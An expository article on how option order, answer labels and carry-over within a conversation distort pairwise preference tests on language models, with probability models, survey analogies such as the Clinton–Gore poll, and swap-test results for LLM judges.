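# Order effects and context carry-over in preference tests on language models, and the use of fresh contexts to control them

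## How a preference test on a language model works, and where order enters

In a preference test on a language model, a researcher asks the model a series of pairwise queries, each about which of two options it prefers, and infers from the answers what it favours. The answers can change even when the options stay the same, because a query has to list one option before the other, and because the model's earlier answers may still be part of its input when the next query arrives.

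Guan, Roosta and colleagues (2025), in *The Order Effect*, give a small example of how the order of options can change a model's answer. They told GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, about a son who can build a Lego castle from the instructions and a daughter who can design a Lego garden to go with it, and asked which child was smarter. The model picked the son when the choices were "a) my son b) my daughter" and the daughter when they were "a) my daughter b) my son". The researchers ran the two versions in parallel, in separate chats on the ChatGPT website while logged out, so that neither chat could contain anything from the other. They point out that an answer like this might lead researchers to discuss gender bias and overlook the simpler explanation of order.

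Two answers are weak evidence. Models usually generate text with some randomness, so the same prompt sent twice might also have produced a son and a daughter. The first option was also labeled "a" in both chats, so the letter could have influenced the answers, rather than the position.

Much research depends on queries like this one. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 described outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", built a ranking of values for each model, and reported cases in which models valued AIs over humans. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, covers task preferences in the welfare chapter of its system card for Claude Mythos Preview. A system card is the report a developer publishes alongside a model. According to the LessWrong post *Do LLMs have stable preferences*, Anthropic turned pairwise comparisons into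 a ranking for the earlier Claude 4 card using Elo scores, the method that rates chess players from their results. Social scientists put similar closed questions to models that stand in for survey respondents. Developers also use models as graders that decide which of two texts is better, and a grader that favors the first position rewards whichever text the software puts there.

### From text to an answer

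A language model works on tokens, each of which is a word, part of a word or sometimes a single character. Anthropic's *Glossary* gives the length of a token for Claude as roughly 3.5 English characters. Given the text so far, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give an example with a toy vocabulary of four words. After "So long and thanks for", "all" has a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The program draws one word from this distribution, adds it to the text and computes a new distribution for the longer text. If it draws "all", the most likely next word is "the", at 0.77.

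A language model generates text autoregressively, so each token depends on all the text before it, including the model's own output. This alone can produce carry-over, the influence of earlier questions and answers on a later answer.

The probabilities come from raw scores, one per token. The model's software raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, so the results sum to one. Before that step, it can divide every score by a temperature, τ. Lowering the temperature shifts probability toward the most likely tokens, and raising it spreads probability more evenly. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.95 at τ = 0.1 and falls to 0.27 at τ = 10. At temperature 0, the program should always take the most likely token, though Anthropic warns that identical inputs can still produce different outputs.

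For a question with two possible answers, A and B, the convenient measure is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of A divided by the probability of B. Zero means that the answers are equally likely, and a positive number favours A. If the raw scores are *a* and *b*, then

log-odds of A over B = ln( p(A) / p(B) ) = (*a* − *b*) / τ.

Changing the temperature changes the strength of a preference but not its direction. If a model answers A with probability 0.6 at τ = 1, the log-odds are about 0.41. At τ = 0.1 the log-odds are ten times larger, and the probability of A is 0.98. A researcher who only counted answers would see a mild preference at τ = 1 and a strong one at τ = 0.1, even though the model's scores are the same. A low temperature can likewise make a mild lean toward whichever option comes first look strong.

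### What a conversation consists of

A model's context is the text it can take into account at once, and the context window is the limit on its length. The context usually starts with a system prompt, an instruction about role and tone that the software adds without showing it to the user. The user's messages and the model's replies follow.

A chat model keeps no record from one call to the next. OpenAI's developer guide *Conversation state* describes each request for text as "independent and stateless", and Jurafsky and Martin note that prompting doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers set in training. A conversation continues only because the software resends the earlier text with each new message. Newer features store the conversation on OpenAI's servers so that developers don't have to resend it themselves, but OpenAI still bills every earlier token as input.

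Earlier questions and answers cannot affect a reply if the researcher leaves them out of the request. A fresh context is a new conversation started for a single query, with none of the earlier questions or answers in it. A question's standalone answer is the answer it gets in a fresh context. The fresh context still contains the system prompt and the wording of the query. Researchers can also include an invented conversation history because, according to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the API accepts earlier assistant messages that did not come from Claude.

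Web interfaces give less control. Guan and colleagues warn that when a chat product retains past context, the order and pattern of early inputs can influence later responses, so they logged out for the Lego question.

### Three tasks, three pairs

A typical template, used by Mazeika and colleagues, presents two states of the world as "Option A" and "Option B", asks which the model would prefer, and tells it to respond with only "A" or "B". A pairwise query that allows no tie, refusal or "no preference" answer is a forced choice. *Mind the Gap* (2026) relaxes this restriction by adding "Equal" and "Depends" to the two actions in a set of moral dilemmas. Under a forced choice, a model with no preference must still produce a letter, so something other than the content of the options determines which one.

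Suppose a researcher wants to find out how a model ranks three tasks: writing a poem, fixing a program and translating a letter. Suppose also, as an extreme case, that the model has no preference among the tasks and always picks the first option. The researcher asks "poem or program?", "program or letter?" and "poem or letter?", and the model picks poem, program and poem. These answers form a consistent ranking, with the poem first and the letter last, but it comes entirely from the order of the options in each question.

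Had the last query read "letter or poem?", the answers would have formed a cycle, and the researcher might have suspected a problem. But only two of the eight ways to order the options within the three pairs produce a cycle. The other six produce a clean ranking, so checking the answers for consistency will usually miss the problem when each pair appears in only one order. Asking each pair in both orders reveals it, because every option then wins exactly once against every other.

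An option order effect is a change in the model's choice caused by which option comes first within a query. It can occur in the first question of a test. A preference for a label is a separate effect, since a researcher can move the labels independently of the options. *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026) separates the two by asking models to choose among four arbitrary identifiers (ZK, MP, RV and QT) in changing orders, 50 times per model, and counting each choice both by identifier and by position in the list.

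Now take a different model, one with no pull toward either place, and put the three queries to it in a single conversation. It answers "poem" to the first. By the time the last query offers the poem against the letter, the context already contains a turn in which the model picked the poem. The answer comes from

p( answer 3 | system prompt, query 1, answer 1, query 2, answer 2, query 3 ),

whereas in a fresh context it comes from

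p( answer 3 | system prompt, query 3 ).

These two probabilities need not be equal. The model might choose the poem again for consistency, or choose the letter because it has already had the poem. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, found this kind of carry-over in 22 models. For example, a Yes or No in the model's earlier turn about whether chess is a sport shifts its answer to a different question about chess.

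A question order effect is a change in an answer caused by the questions that came before it in the same conversation. Pollsters have long known that this happens with people. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (Kang, 2026) cites a September 1997 Gallup poll in which 50% of respondents called Bill Clinton honest and trustworthy when asked about him first, and 57% did when asked about him after Al Gore. Gore's figure was 68% when he came first and 60% when he came after Clinton. Pollsters have to split the sample because they can't make respondents forget an earlier question, but a researcher testing a model can start a new conversation.

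Neither remedy can replace the other. Swapping the options in the last query leaves the earlier "poem" in the context, and a fresh context still has one of the two options in first place. Fresh contexts also leave fewer orderings to check. The three pairs yield six prompts, two for each pair, and a researcher can easily run them all. In one conversation, the same pairs can be asked in six sequences with eight layouts of the options, which makes 48 scripts, and each script branches further depending on the model's answers.

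### Three ways to put many questions

*QSTN* (Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2025) presents a software framework for running questionnaires on language models, and its terms for the ways of asking questions are also useful for preference tests. In sequential presentation, the questions follow one another in the same conversation. In battery presentation, one prompt contains all the questions, and the model answers them in a single response. In single-item presentation, each question gets a new context. The token counts and run times below are for 16 questions put to Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The token counts are for one simulated respondent, and the times are for three full runs of 7,530 respondents each.

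| Presentation | What the context holds besides the question | Option order effect | Question order effect | Calls | Input tokens | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | Earlier questions and answers | Possible | Possible | 16 | 8,216 | 9 h 29 min |
| Battery | All the other questions, and the answers so far | Possible | Possible | 1 | 723 | 1 h 35 min |
| Single-item | No other question or answer | Possible | Ruled out | 16 | 4,288 | 3 h 22 min |

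Sequential presentation uses the most tokens because every call resends the history. Each question already answered adds about 33 tokens to a call, so the last of 16 calls carries about 495 extra tokens. The total resent text grows roughly with the square of the number of questions. That is tolerable for 16 questions, but the total would be far larger for the 124,750 possible pairs of the 500 outcomes used by Mazeika and colleagues.

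Presenting the questions as a battery saves tokens, especially where each question would otherwise need its own long description of the person the model is to imitate. *SCBO* (2026), which describes one question per prompt as the prevailing practice in simulated surveys, reports that on the World Values Survey this shared background averages 491 tokens per answer, against 71 for the question itself. It proposes batching the questions instead. But in a battery every question precedes every answer, so a later question can affect an earlier answer, which cannot happen in a sequential conversation. The model also writes each answer with its previous answers in context. In *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026), Google's Gemini answered a 36-item questionnaire in a single call for each of 1,144 simulated people. A random order of items raised the average scores on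 five-point scales by between 0.05 and 0.30 compared with the fixed order.

Whether this counts as an error depends on the purpose of the test. Kreutner and colleagues recommend the battery as the default for surveys with long persona descriptions, partly because it brought the spread of answers closer to that of human respondents for most of the models they tested. The people those models imitate also answered one question after another, so an accurate imitation may include some carry-over. A test of the model's own preferences has no human questionnaire to match, so the standalone answer is the natural thing to measure.

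Single-item presentation keeps other items from influencing an answer, but the format of the query still can. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 models a 300-item personality questionnaire with every item in a fresh context. They attributed 81–90% of the variation between models to a tendency to answer toward one end of the scale regardless of the item, compared with 9–16% among people. For choices between gambles, they insist on labelling the risky option A in some problems and B in others, because a model that simply favours B would appear risk-seeking if the risky option were always B.

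## What probability models say about order and carry-over

Researchers who ask about every pair in both orders usually average the two results, expecting the bias toward the first option to cancel. Simple probability models show how much of it cancels, and why averaging over question orders does not remove carry-over in the same way.

### Preference and position in a single query

The Bradley–Terry model turns pairwise choices into a scale. It gives each option *i* a score *b*ᵢ and sets the log-odds of choosing *i* over *j* to *b*ᵢ − *b*ⱼ. Only differences between scores matter, so adding the same number to every score changes nothing. The original model ignores order. Davidson and Beaver extended it in 1977 with a position term, *a*:

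log-odds of choosing *i* when *i* comes first = *b*ᵢ − *b*ⱼ + *a*

log-odds of choosing *i* when *i* comes second = *b*ᵢ − *b*ⱼ − *a*

A positive *a* favors the first option, and a negative *a* favors the second. The term works like home advantage in sports. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses this extension, with a different *a* for each language model, to separate the effect of position from preference when the models grade texts. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends this kind of probability model over average win rates.

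A model that mildly prefers writing a poem to fixing a program, with a score difference of 0.5, would choose the poem 62% of the time if position had no effect. The table shows how its choices change as the advantage of being listed first grows.

| Position term *a* | Poem wins when first | Poem wins when second | Average of the two rates | Rate recovered by averaging log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
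| 0 | 62.2% | 62.2% | 62.2% | 62.2% |
| 1 | 81.8% | 37.8% | 59.8% | 62.2% |
| 3 | 97.1% | 7.6% | 52.3% | 62.2% |
| 5 | 99.6% | 1.1% | 50.3% | 62.2% |

The score difference is the same in every row, but at *a* = 5 a researcher who averaged the raw choices would report that the model has no preference. Averaging the log-odds from the two orders recovers the score difference. The log-odds are 1.5 and −0.5 at *a* = 1, and 5.5 and −4.5 at *a* = 5, and both pairs average 0.5. Half the difference between the two log-odds is *a*. Some researchers would treat a choice that flips with the order as indifference regardless of the log-odds, because they define preference differently.

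The averages in the table differ because probabilities can't go above 1 or below 0. A strong position effect puts the poem's win rate close to 1 when the poem comes first and close to 0 when it comes second. Near those limits, neither a stronger position effect nor the preference can change the win rate much.

Averaging log-odds is easy when the researcher can read the model's probabilities directly, but much harder with sampled answers. At *a* = 5, with 1,000 queries per order, the model would choose the second option only about 15 times in total, 11 when that option is the poem and 4 when it is the program. All the evidence for the preference is in those 15 answers. With 20 queries per order, there is a 74% chance that the model chooses the first option every time. The sample log-odds are then infinite, and the researcher learns only that *a* is large.

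Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, calculated how much averaging over the two orders weakens a preference. Let *D* be the probability of choosing the first of two equally good options minus the probability of choosing the second. In the model above, *D* = tanh(*a*/2). For options of nearly equal score, averaging multiplies the apparent score difference by about 1 − *D*². A grader that picks the first of two equal texts 90% of the time has *D* = 0.8, so averaging shrinks a small score difference to about 36% of its true size. In the poem example, the factor is 0.79 at *a* = 1 and 0.027 at *a* = 5.

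They tested the formula on judgments by 18 language models. They estimated position effects and text quality on 594 prompts, then used 198 other prompts to fit each grader's sensitivity with and without its position effect. For the 15 graders whose results allowed a comparison, the observed shrinkage followed the prediction closely, with a correlation of 0.99 between the logarithms of the two. Averaging the two orders left Llama-4-Scout with 54% of its position-adjusted sensitivity, and gemma-3n-E4B with 71%.

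If two models had identical scores for every task, the one with the stronger pull toward the first place would appear to have weaker preferences after averaging. Within one model, averaging preserves the ranking of options, because a preferred option still wins more than half the time, but it distorts the distances between them. Suppose three tasks have scores of 4, 2 and 0, and the position term is 5. After averaging, the top task beats the middle one 52.3% of the time, and the middle one beats the bottom one equally often. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to those two results predicts that the top task beats the bottom one 54.6% of the time, but the actual figure is 63.4%. Cai and colleagues therefore object to fitting the model to order-averaged data. Combining the orders first is nevertheless an established practice. *Who can we trust?* (2026), for example, makes the probabilities from the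 two orders symmetric before fitting.

Sometimes a researcher can separate the effect of position from preference even if each pair appears in only one order. With the earlier queries "poem or program?", "program or letter?" and "poem or letter?", adding the first two log-odds and subtracting the third cancels the scores and leaves *a*. If all three log-odds equal 3, then *a* is 3 and the model has no preference among the tasks. Cai and colleagues' general condition is that the comparisons link all the options and contain a closed loop in which the number of steps that follow the listing order differs from the number that go against it. A test that compares every task with one reference task, always listed second, contains no loop, so a pull toward the first place would be indistinguishable from a dislike of the reference task.

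The calculation for the three single-order queries assumes that *a* is the same for every pair. This is doubtful, since Cai and colleagues cite evidence that order sensitivity varies with the task and the difficulty of the comparison. Asking each pair in both orders allows a separate *a* for each pair.

Even then, averaging log-odds gives the right answer only if position adds a constant to them. The language model might instead take the first option blindly in some share of queries and choose by preference in the rest. Win rates of 82% and 38% would then mean that it chooses blindly in 44% of queries and picks the poem in 67% of the others, rather than the 62% from averaging log-odds. Testing one pair in both orders gives two win rates, and each account has two unknowns, so both fit perfectly. Telling them apart requires several pairs.

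No correction can recover a preference that doesn't affect the answers. When Liu and colleagues showed the same texts in both orders, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B chose the first text in more than 99% of judgments. In their held-out test, its fitted sensitivity was zero even when the fit included the position effect.

### Carry-over from one question to the next

Bradley–Terry models are usually fitted on the assumption that the comparisons are independent, as *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) points out. A conversation gives no such guarantee. For queries *q*₁, *q*₂, …, *q*ₙ and answers *x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ, the chain rule of probability gives

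p(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) = p(*x*₁ | *q*₁) · p(*x*₂ | *q*₁, *x*₁, *q*₂) · … · p(*x*ₙ | *q*₁, *x*₁, …, *q*ₙ).

With a fresh context for each query, this becomes

p(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) = p(*x*₁ | *q*₁) · p(*x*₂ | *q*₂) · … · p(*x*ₙ | *q*ₙ).

Every factor in the second formula is a standalone answer probability, but only the opening factor in the first formula is. The chain rule also doesn't require the answer probabilities for a pair of questions to be the same in both orders. Asking A and then B produces a different text from asking B and then A, so the model has a separate distribution of answers for each order.

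The simplest model of carry-over is repetition. With probability *r*, the second answer copies the first. Otherwise, it is drawn from the standalone probabilities as if the first question had never come up. If *p*_A and *p*_B are the standalone rates of "yes", then

rate of "yes" to B after A = *r* · *p*_A + (1 − *r*) · *p*_B.

Suppose the standalone rates are 0.8 for A and 0.4 for B, and the model copies its first answer with probability *r* = 0.3. When B comes second, its rate is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.52. This shift of 0.12 equals *r*(*p*_A − *p*_B), so copying has a larger effect when the standalone rates are further apart. When A comes second, its rate falls by the same amount.

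| | "Yes" to A | "Yes" to B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh context | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Second in a conversation | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.16 |
| Average over both question orders | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.28 |

Counterbalancing the question order gives an estimate of 0.46 for B, but B's standalone rate is 0.40. Swapping two options changes the position effect from +*a* to −*a*, so averaging the log-odds cancels it. Carry-over doesn't cancel, because question A raises the rate for B when A comes first and has no effect when A comes second, so the average keeps half of the increase. More data would only make the estimate of 0.46 more precise. To get 0.40, the researcher has to use only the conversations in which B came first, where B is in a fresh context.

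Balancing the order of questions removes less of the carry-over in longer questionnaires. Suppose B appears among nine other questions, each with a standalone rate of 0.8, and the researcher puts B in each of the ten places equally often. B keeps its standalone rate of 0.4 when it comes first and has a rate of 0.52 in the other nine places. Its average is 0.508, so nearly all the carry-over remains.

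The result also depends on what the model copies. In a pairwise query, it might repeat the letter of its last answer rather than anything about the options. If the researcher randomizes which option gets which letter each time, copying a letter favors neither option on average. It instead adds noise that pulls the choice rate toward 50%, so the preference looks weaker than it is. With *r* = 0.3, a standalone rate of 0.4 would become 0.43.

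Copying is a deliberately crude assumption. A real language model might avoid repeating itself, in which case B would fall below 0.40 after A and the counterbalanced average would be too low. The repetition model makes carry-over easy to express in log-odds. In the example, the rate of "yes" to B is 0.58 after a "yes" to A and 0.28 after a "no", and the difference of 1.27 in log-odds is called the coupling. Armstrong measured the coupling in real models by fixing the first answer.

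### How carry-over manufactures consistency

Carry-over can make a model's answers consistent even when the model has no real preference, though researchers often take consistent answers as a sign of one.

Suppose a model is indifferent between a poem and a program and has no bias toward the option listed first or second. If a researcher asks it to choose ten times, each time in a fresh context, the chance of ten identical answers is 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or 0.2%, so a run of ten poems would be strong evidence of a preference. Now suppose the researcher asks all ten times in one conversation, and the model copies its last answer with probability 0.8 and otherwise chooses at random. Each new answer matches the previous one with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, so the chance of ten identical answers is 0.9⁹, or 39%.

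The copied answers also make the sample look larger than it is. In this model, the average answer over a long conversation has about nine times the variance it would have if the answers were independent. Nine hundred answers therefore give about as much information as a hundred independent ones, and a confidence interval that treats them as independent is about a third as wide as it should be.

Asking another question before repeating the first may not make the repeated answer more informative, because the first answer stays in the context. Theories of human answers differ on whether an intervening question matters. *Quantum-like cognition and decision-making in the light of quantum measurement theory* describes a respondent who answers question A, then B, then A again, and typically repeats the first answer to A with certainty. Busemeyer and Wang (2017), in *Is there a problem with quantum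 models of psychological measurements?*, start from a theory in which an immediate repeat is certain to match, but an intervening question can make the answer uncertain again. On either account, an immediate repeat gives little new information about how strongly a person holds the answer.

Carry-over can also hide cycles, in which a model chooses the poem over the program, the program over the letter, and the letter over the poem. If an indifferent model chooses independently and with equal probability in each of the three pairs, two of the eight possible results are cycles, so it produces a cycle a quarter of the time. A model that keeps each answer consistent with its earlier ones produces no cycles. If it has chosen the poem over the program and the program over the letter, it then chooses the poem over the letter.

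Such a model produces a perfect ranking in every conversation, but the ranking changes from one conversation to the next, and the changes are not fully random. Suppose every conversation starts with "poem or program?" and then "program or letter?", and the model flips a coin whenever its earlier answers leave it free to choose. The program then ends up in the middle of the ranking half the time, instead of the third expected for three equally valued tasks, only because it appears in both of the first two queries.

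In fresh contexts, the absence of cycles is informative when there are enough options, because independent coin flips avoid cycles in 75% of cases with three options, 12% with five, and about one in ten million with ten. The researcher still has to vary the option order to rule out a ranking produced by position alone. Within a single conversation, these percentages can't be used to infer a preference, because a model could be perfectly consistent by reading its own earlier answers.

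### The Clinton–Gore poll and the QQ equality

On September 6 and 7, 1997, Gallup asked 1,002 people about Bill Clinton and Al Gore, about half of them in each order. Each politician's rating moved toward the other's when his question came second, which at first seems to fit the repetition model. *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests* (Wang and Busemeyer, 2013) gives the joint answers of the 879 people who said "yes" or "no" to both questions.

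| Answers | Clinton first | Gore first |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 48.99% | 56.25% |
| Yes to Clinton, no to Gore | 4.47% | 2.55% |
| No to Clinton, yes to Gore | 17.67% | 19.91% |
| No to both | 28.86% | 21.30% |
| The two answers disagree | 22.14% | 22.46% |

Although both ratings shifted with the order, the proportion of respondents who gave different answers about the two men barely changed. Wang and Busemeyer had predicted this from a mathematical model. Under their QQ equality, named for "quantum question", the probability of giving different answers to two yes/no questions is the same in both orders. The difference between the two probabilities, *q*, should therefore be zero. In this poll it was −0.003.

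Their model borrows the mathematics of quantum theory without assuming that anything quantum happens in the brain. A vector *s* of length one represents a person's beliefs. Projection matrices *A* and *B* represent a "yes" to each question, and *I* − *A* and *I* − *B* represent a "no", where *I* is the identity matrix. Answering a question projects the vector onto the part of the space that belongs to the answer, and the squared length of the result is the answer's probability. Because the first projection changes the vector, the order of the questions can matter. The probability of different answers when A comes first is *s*ᵀ*Ms*, where

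*M* = *A*(*I* − *B*)*A* + (*I* − *A*)*B*(*I* − *A*) = *A* + *B* − *AB* − *BA*.

Swapping *A* and *B* leaves the right-hand side unchanged, so the probability is the same in both orders. The proof uses no adjustable parameters, so the equality is an unusually strict prediction for psychology.

The equality has held up well in surveys. In a 2014 follow-up, Wang, Busemeyer and two colleagues examined 66 Pew surveys that had varied the order of two questions. Taken together, the surveys showed clear order effects (p = 0.0004) but no significant departure from the equality (p = 0.46). Costello and Watts reproduce these results in *Invariants in probabilistic reasoning*.

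The equality failed in one of the Gallup polls that Wang and Busemeyer analyzed, which asked whether the baseball players Pete Rose and Shoeless Joe Jackson should be eligible for the Hall of Fame. In that poll, *q* was 0.15. Wang and Busemeyer attribute the failure to the background information that interviewers read out before each question, since their derivation assumes that only the preceding question changes the context. Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi (2015), in *Beyond-Quantum Modeling of Question Order Effects and Response Replicability in Psychological Measurements*, find this unconvincing, because the interviewers could have made the same information part of the question. The objection has some force, because if a long question is still one question, the equality should hold for it too.

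A language model that satisfied the equality would not thereby have shown quantum-like reasoning. Kang proves that plain repetition satisfies it exactly. Two answers can differ only if the model does not copy the first one, which has probability 1 − *r*, and two independent draws then happen to differ. The probability of different answers is therefore

(1 − *r*) · [*p*_A(1 − *p*_B) + (1 − *p*_A)*p*_B],

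and swapping A and B does not change it. With the earlier values of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3, it is 0.7 × 0.56 = 0.392 in both orders. The model passes the test perfectly while carry-over moves each answer by 12 percentage points.

The proof requires copying to be equally likely in all cases. If the model copies a "yes" more often than a "no", *q* becomes ("no" copying rate − "yes" copying rate) × (*p*_A − *p*_B). With copying rates of 0.5 for "yes" and 0.1 for "no", and the same standalone rates, *q* would be −0.16. Ordinary copying can therefore also cause a violation.

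Repetition is still a poor explanation of the human data, because copying an earlier answer can only pull two ratings together. In a 1995 poll on Newt Gingrich and Bob Dole, Gingrich had the lower rating, and it fell from 48% to 41% when people were asked about him second, while Dole's rose from 69% to 71%. In a 1996 poll on racial hostility, the rates for both questions rose when they were asked second. Both polls satisfied the QQ equality. Kang also recounts a test from the 2014 follow-up. If people repeated their first answer, order effects would grow in proportion to the difference between the standalone rates, but the correlation was only 0.04.

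Other accounts without quantum theory also fit. Costello and Watts derive the equality from a model in which answering one question makes some memories easier to sample for the next. In *Are Quantum Models for Order Effects Quantum?*, Moreira and Wichert (2017) get the same results as the quantum model from classical projections. Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi fit the Clinton–Gore figures exactly with a more general model, in which *q* is close to zero only because two contributions of about 0.05 nearly cancel. The equality can therefore rule out some explanations of an order effect without identifying a single one as correct.

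### When the probabilities are nearly all zero or one

Kang turned the equality into a test for language models and tried it on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open model from Alibaba. Ten of the 18 question pairs came from old surveys, including the pair about Clinton and Gore. For three more, Kang replaced the names in old questions, for instance with Tony Blair and Gordon Brown, to check whether the model had memorized the polls. The other five pairs were new.

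For each pair, Kang read the model's probabilities for the first question, then continued the conversation once with each of the two possible answers. Weighting each continuation by the probability of its first answer gives the full joint distribution, including combinations that the model would almost never produce by itself. Kang did this in both question orders. For the 13 survey-based pairs, the answers were labeled A and B, and Kang also swapped the labels, so that A meant "yes" in one version and "no" in the other.

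Thirteen of the 18 pairs violated the equality, with *q* outside a tolerance of 0.02. These results are hard to interpret because the model gave most of its answers a probability near 1. Kang calls a pair saturated if the model gives one answer a probability above 0.99 at more than half of the points measured. Seventeen of the 18 pairs were saturated. Kang then told the model to answer as an average adult American would have answered in the year of the original survey. This was possible for eight pairs, seven of which were saturated.

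A passed test can mean little here, as one of the five successes shows. When the first question of this pair came first, the model answered "yes" to both questions with probability 0.39 and "no" to both with probability 0.61. In the other order, it answered "no" to both every time. Reversing the questions therefore lowered both "yes" rates by 39 percentage points. The equality still held because the two answers always matched in both orders, which made *q* zero.

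For some pairs, the letters mattered as much as the questions. Changing which letter stood for which answer changed the verdict for four of the 13 lettered pairs. For Clinton and Gore, *q* was −0.56 under one mapping and +0.92 under the other, so the average of +0.18 is far from both values. Similarly, averaging a strong position effect over two orders balances the design but hides how much the answers depended on position.

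Saturation makes such reversals easier to interpret in one respect. Suppose that swapping the letters moves an answer's probability from above 0.99 to below 0.01, or from log-odds above about 4.6 to below about -4.6. If labels, like the position term, add a constant to the log-odds, the letter's effect must be larger than both 4.6 and the preference between the answers, so the model's near-certainty reflects the letter.

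For other answers, saturation hides the strength of a preference. Log-odds of 6 and 12 correspond to probabilities of 99.75% and 99.9994%, and both would look unanimous in a few hundred sampled answers. Saturation also hides carry-over. If a model answers "yes" with near-certainty to each question when asked alone, copying the first answer gives the same result as ignoring it, so no number of ordinary conversations will reveal *r*. Writing the opposite first answer into the context can reveal it, which is one reason for Kang's two branches.

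Kang's results come from one small model and one way of asking, so they don't show how common saturation is. The pilot also doesn't establish what causes it. Kang suggests that training models to follow instructions may make them commit firmly to one answer, that models may favor certain letters regardless of the options they label, or that some preferences may really be that strong. A strong preference should at least persist when the letters are swapped, so Kang recommends checking for saturation and swapping the letters before interpreting the probabilities further.

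## Experiments that swap the two options

In a swap test, researchers give a model the same pair of options twice, once in each order, with a fresh context for each query. For options *i* and *j*, there are four possible results: the model picks *i* both times, picks *j* both times, picks whichever comes first, or picks whichever comes second.

One such test proves little if the model samples its answers. The earlier model prefers a poem to a program by a score difference of 0.5. The table shows how often each result occurs if that model draws each answer independently, with no position effect and with a position term of 1.

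| Result | *a* = 0 | *a* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Poem both times | 38.7% | 30.9% |
| Program both times | 14.3% | 11.3% |
| First option both times | 23.5% | 50.9% |
| Second option both times | 23.5% | 6.9% |

Even without a position effect, the choice flips in 47% of tests, but these flips are evenly split between choosing the first option both times and choosing the second both times. A position effect makes one kind of flip more common than the other. In this statistical model, the ratio of "first both times" to "second both times" is *e*²ᵃ, or 7.4 at *a* = 1, however strongly the language model prefers the poem. If the position term *a* is the same for every pair, a researcher can therefore count each kind of flip over many pairs and estimate *a* from the two totals.

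Evenly split flips can still come from the order rather than from noise. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) repeated 493 requests to the decision model JEV unchanged, and the winner stayed the same in 98.6% of them. Swapping the options changed the winner in 8.8% of pairs in one study and 8.5% in another, so most of those flips came from the order. In the first study, the flips favored the second position by about 3.6 percentage points on average. In the other, the average was only 0.3 points, which suggests that the order favored the first position in some pairs and the second in others. A position term estimated from the totals would miss these opposing effects.

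### Separating position from label

In most swap tests, as in the Lego question, the first option is also labeled A, so these tests can't separate a bias toward the first position from a bias toward the letter A.

Researchers can separate the two by crossing the order with the label mapping. Let *d* be the score difference in favor of the poem, *a* the pull of the first place, and *c* the pull of the letter A. If all three simply add up in the log-odds, the four possible prompts give:

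| Listed first | Listed second | Log-odds of choosing the poem |
|---|---|---|
| A: poem | B: program | *d* + *a* + *c* |
| A: program | B: poem | *d* − *a* − *c* |
| B: poem | A: program | *d* + *a* − *c* |
| B: program | A: poem | *d* − *a* + *c* |

An ordinary swap test uses only the top two rows. If they give log-odds of 1.5 and −0.5, then *d* is 0.5 and *a* + *c* is 1, which could come entirely from position or entirely from the letter. The two effects can also cancel. A model with *a* = 2 and *c* = −2 would pass the swap test but strongly favor the first option in a list without letters.

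Keeping the poem first but relabeling it B changes only the letter, which is enough to find *c*. The fourth prompt then checks whether the effects are additive. If they are, the log-odds in the top two rows must have the same sum as those in the bottom two.

*MM-SystemOneBias* (2026), which tests decision models on text and images, first reverses the order of the options while keeping A in first place and B in second. It then reverses the letters while keeping the options in the same order. For questions with four options, it uses four orders so that each option appears in each place once. Listing B above A is unusual and might itself affect the answer. Identifiers with no natural sequence, such as the ZK and MP mentioned earlier, avoid that problem.

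Older studies disagreed about whether an option's position or its letter mattered more. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) randomized positions and letters separately and found that both affected answers to most survey questions, with the preference for the letter A usually stronger than the preference for the first position. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) found that shuffling options together with their letters couldn't show which effect mattered more, and that models still favored particular symbols after rare ones replaced the letters. *Unveiling Selection Biases* (2024) also tested the two effects separately. According to *GYROval* (2026), the size of the bias is well established, but its direction is still in dispute.

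If the position and label effects are additive, averaging the log-odds over the top two rows removes both, so the dispute matters less to someone who only wants to measure the preference. The distinction between the two effects matters for predicting what the model will do when the labels change or disappear.

### Three models as judges of summaries

*BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) ran swap tests at temperature 0 on three models that judged which of two summaries of a news article was better. The models could answer A, B or C, where C meant a tie. The table shows the number of pairs for which swapping the summaries changed the verdict.

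| Judge | Verdict changed | First both times | Second both times | Other changes | Estimated β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 908 | 1 | 794 | 113 | −2.35 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 329 | 27 | 273 | 29 | −0.57 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 142 | 38 | 68 | 36 | −0.11 |

Zhang and colleagues don't give a total for these counts, but their summary experiments use a sample of 1,000 pairs, with 800 for training and 200 held back. The counts must cover more than the training pairs, because Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict on 908. If the total is 1,000, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict on 91% of pairs and chose the second summary both times on 79%, while GPT-4o-mini changed its verdict on 33% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 14%.

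The last column shows each judge's position term, β, on a scale where it is half of the *a* used here. Negative values favor the second place. Each pair of summaries also has a preference θ and a tie tendency τ. With the summaries in their original order, the probabilities of "first summary", "tie" and "second summary" are proportional to

*e*^(θ + β), *e*^τ and *e*^(−θ − β).

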